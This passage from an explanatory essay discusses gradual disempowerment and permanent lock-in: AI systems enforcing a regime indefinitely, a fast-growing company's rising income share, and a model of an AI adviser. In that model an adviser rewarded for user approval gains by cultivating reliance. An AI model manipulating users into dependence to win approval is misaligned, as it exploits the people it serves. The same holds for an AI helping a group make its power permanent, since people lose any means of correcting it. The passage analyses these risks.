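A low share is less worrying if voters can raise it with next year's budget than if they can never change it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses "lock-in" to mean civilization entering a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. In Forethought's judgement, lock-in is at least as likely as human extinction this century.

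AI systems could make power permanent by enforcing a set of laws or a regime indefinitely. People die and change their minds, but such systems could make exact copies of themselves and compare them with stored originals to check that their goals had not changed. The first division of territory in space could also be permanent, if a group that holds a star system can defend it against much stronger attackers. Even temporary power can lead to permanent power. Forethought imagines a dictator who is secure for only ten years, uses them to gain another twenty, and within that time obtains AI that can keep the regime in place forever.

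Growth could produce a similar sequence without anyone losing income. Suppose a company earns 1% of world income and grows by 30% a year, while everyone else's income grows by 5%. The company earns about 8% of world income after ten years and more than half after 22, by which time everyone else's income has nearly tripled. A test based on falling incomes would never give a warning, but a test based on the company's share would give one many years before it became the largest economic power in the world. Such a lead is far from certain, because rivals would probably copy the company's technology and governments might break the company up. A rising share is a reason to check whether rivals and governments are still able to do so.

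Dependence can also deepen with use. In Oberman's model of an AI adviser, following the advice once makes a person more likely to follow it again. If someone starts by following 5% of the advice, and each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap to complete reliance, they follow 67% after ten rounds. In one of his examples, an adviser rewarded for the user's approval gains by encouraging reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not fifteen. Reliance can fade in this model if the adviser stops cultivating it, so the loss need not be permanent.

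The citizen with the withdrawable income might recover her leverage by going back to work or voting for legal protection. She can't go back to work if AI does her job more cheaply and her skills have faded. Voting for protection works only if she and others act while the government can still overrule whoever pays them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. By that standard, however small her share, her disempowerment is not permanent while an election could still secure her income.
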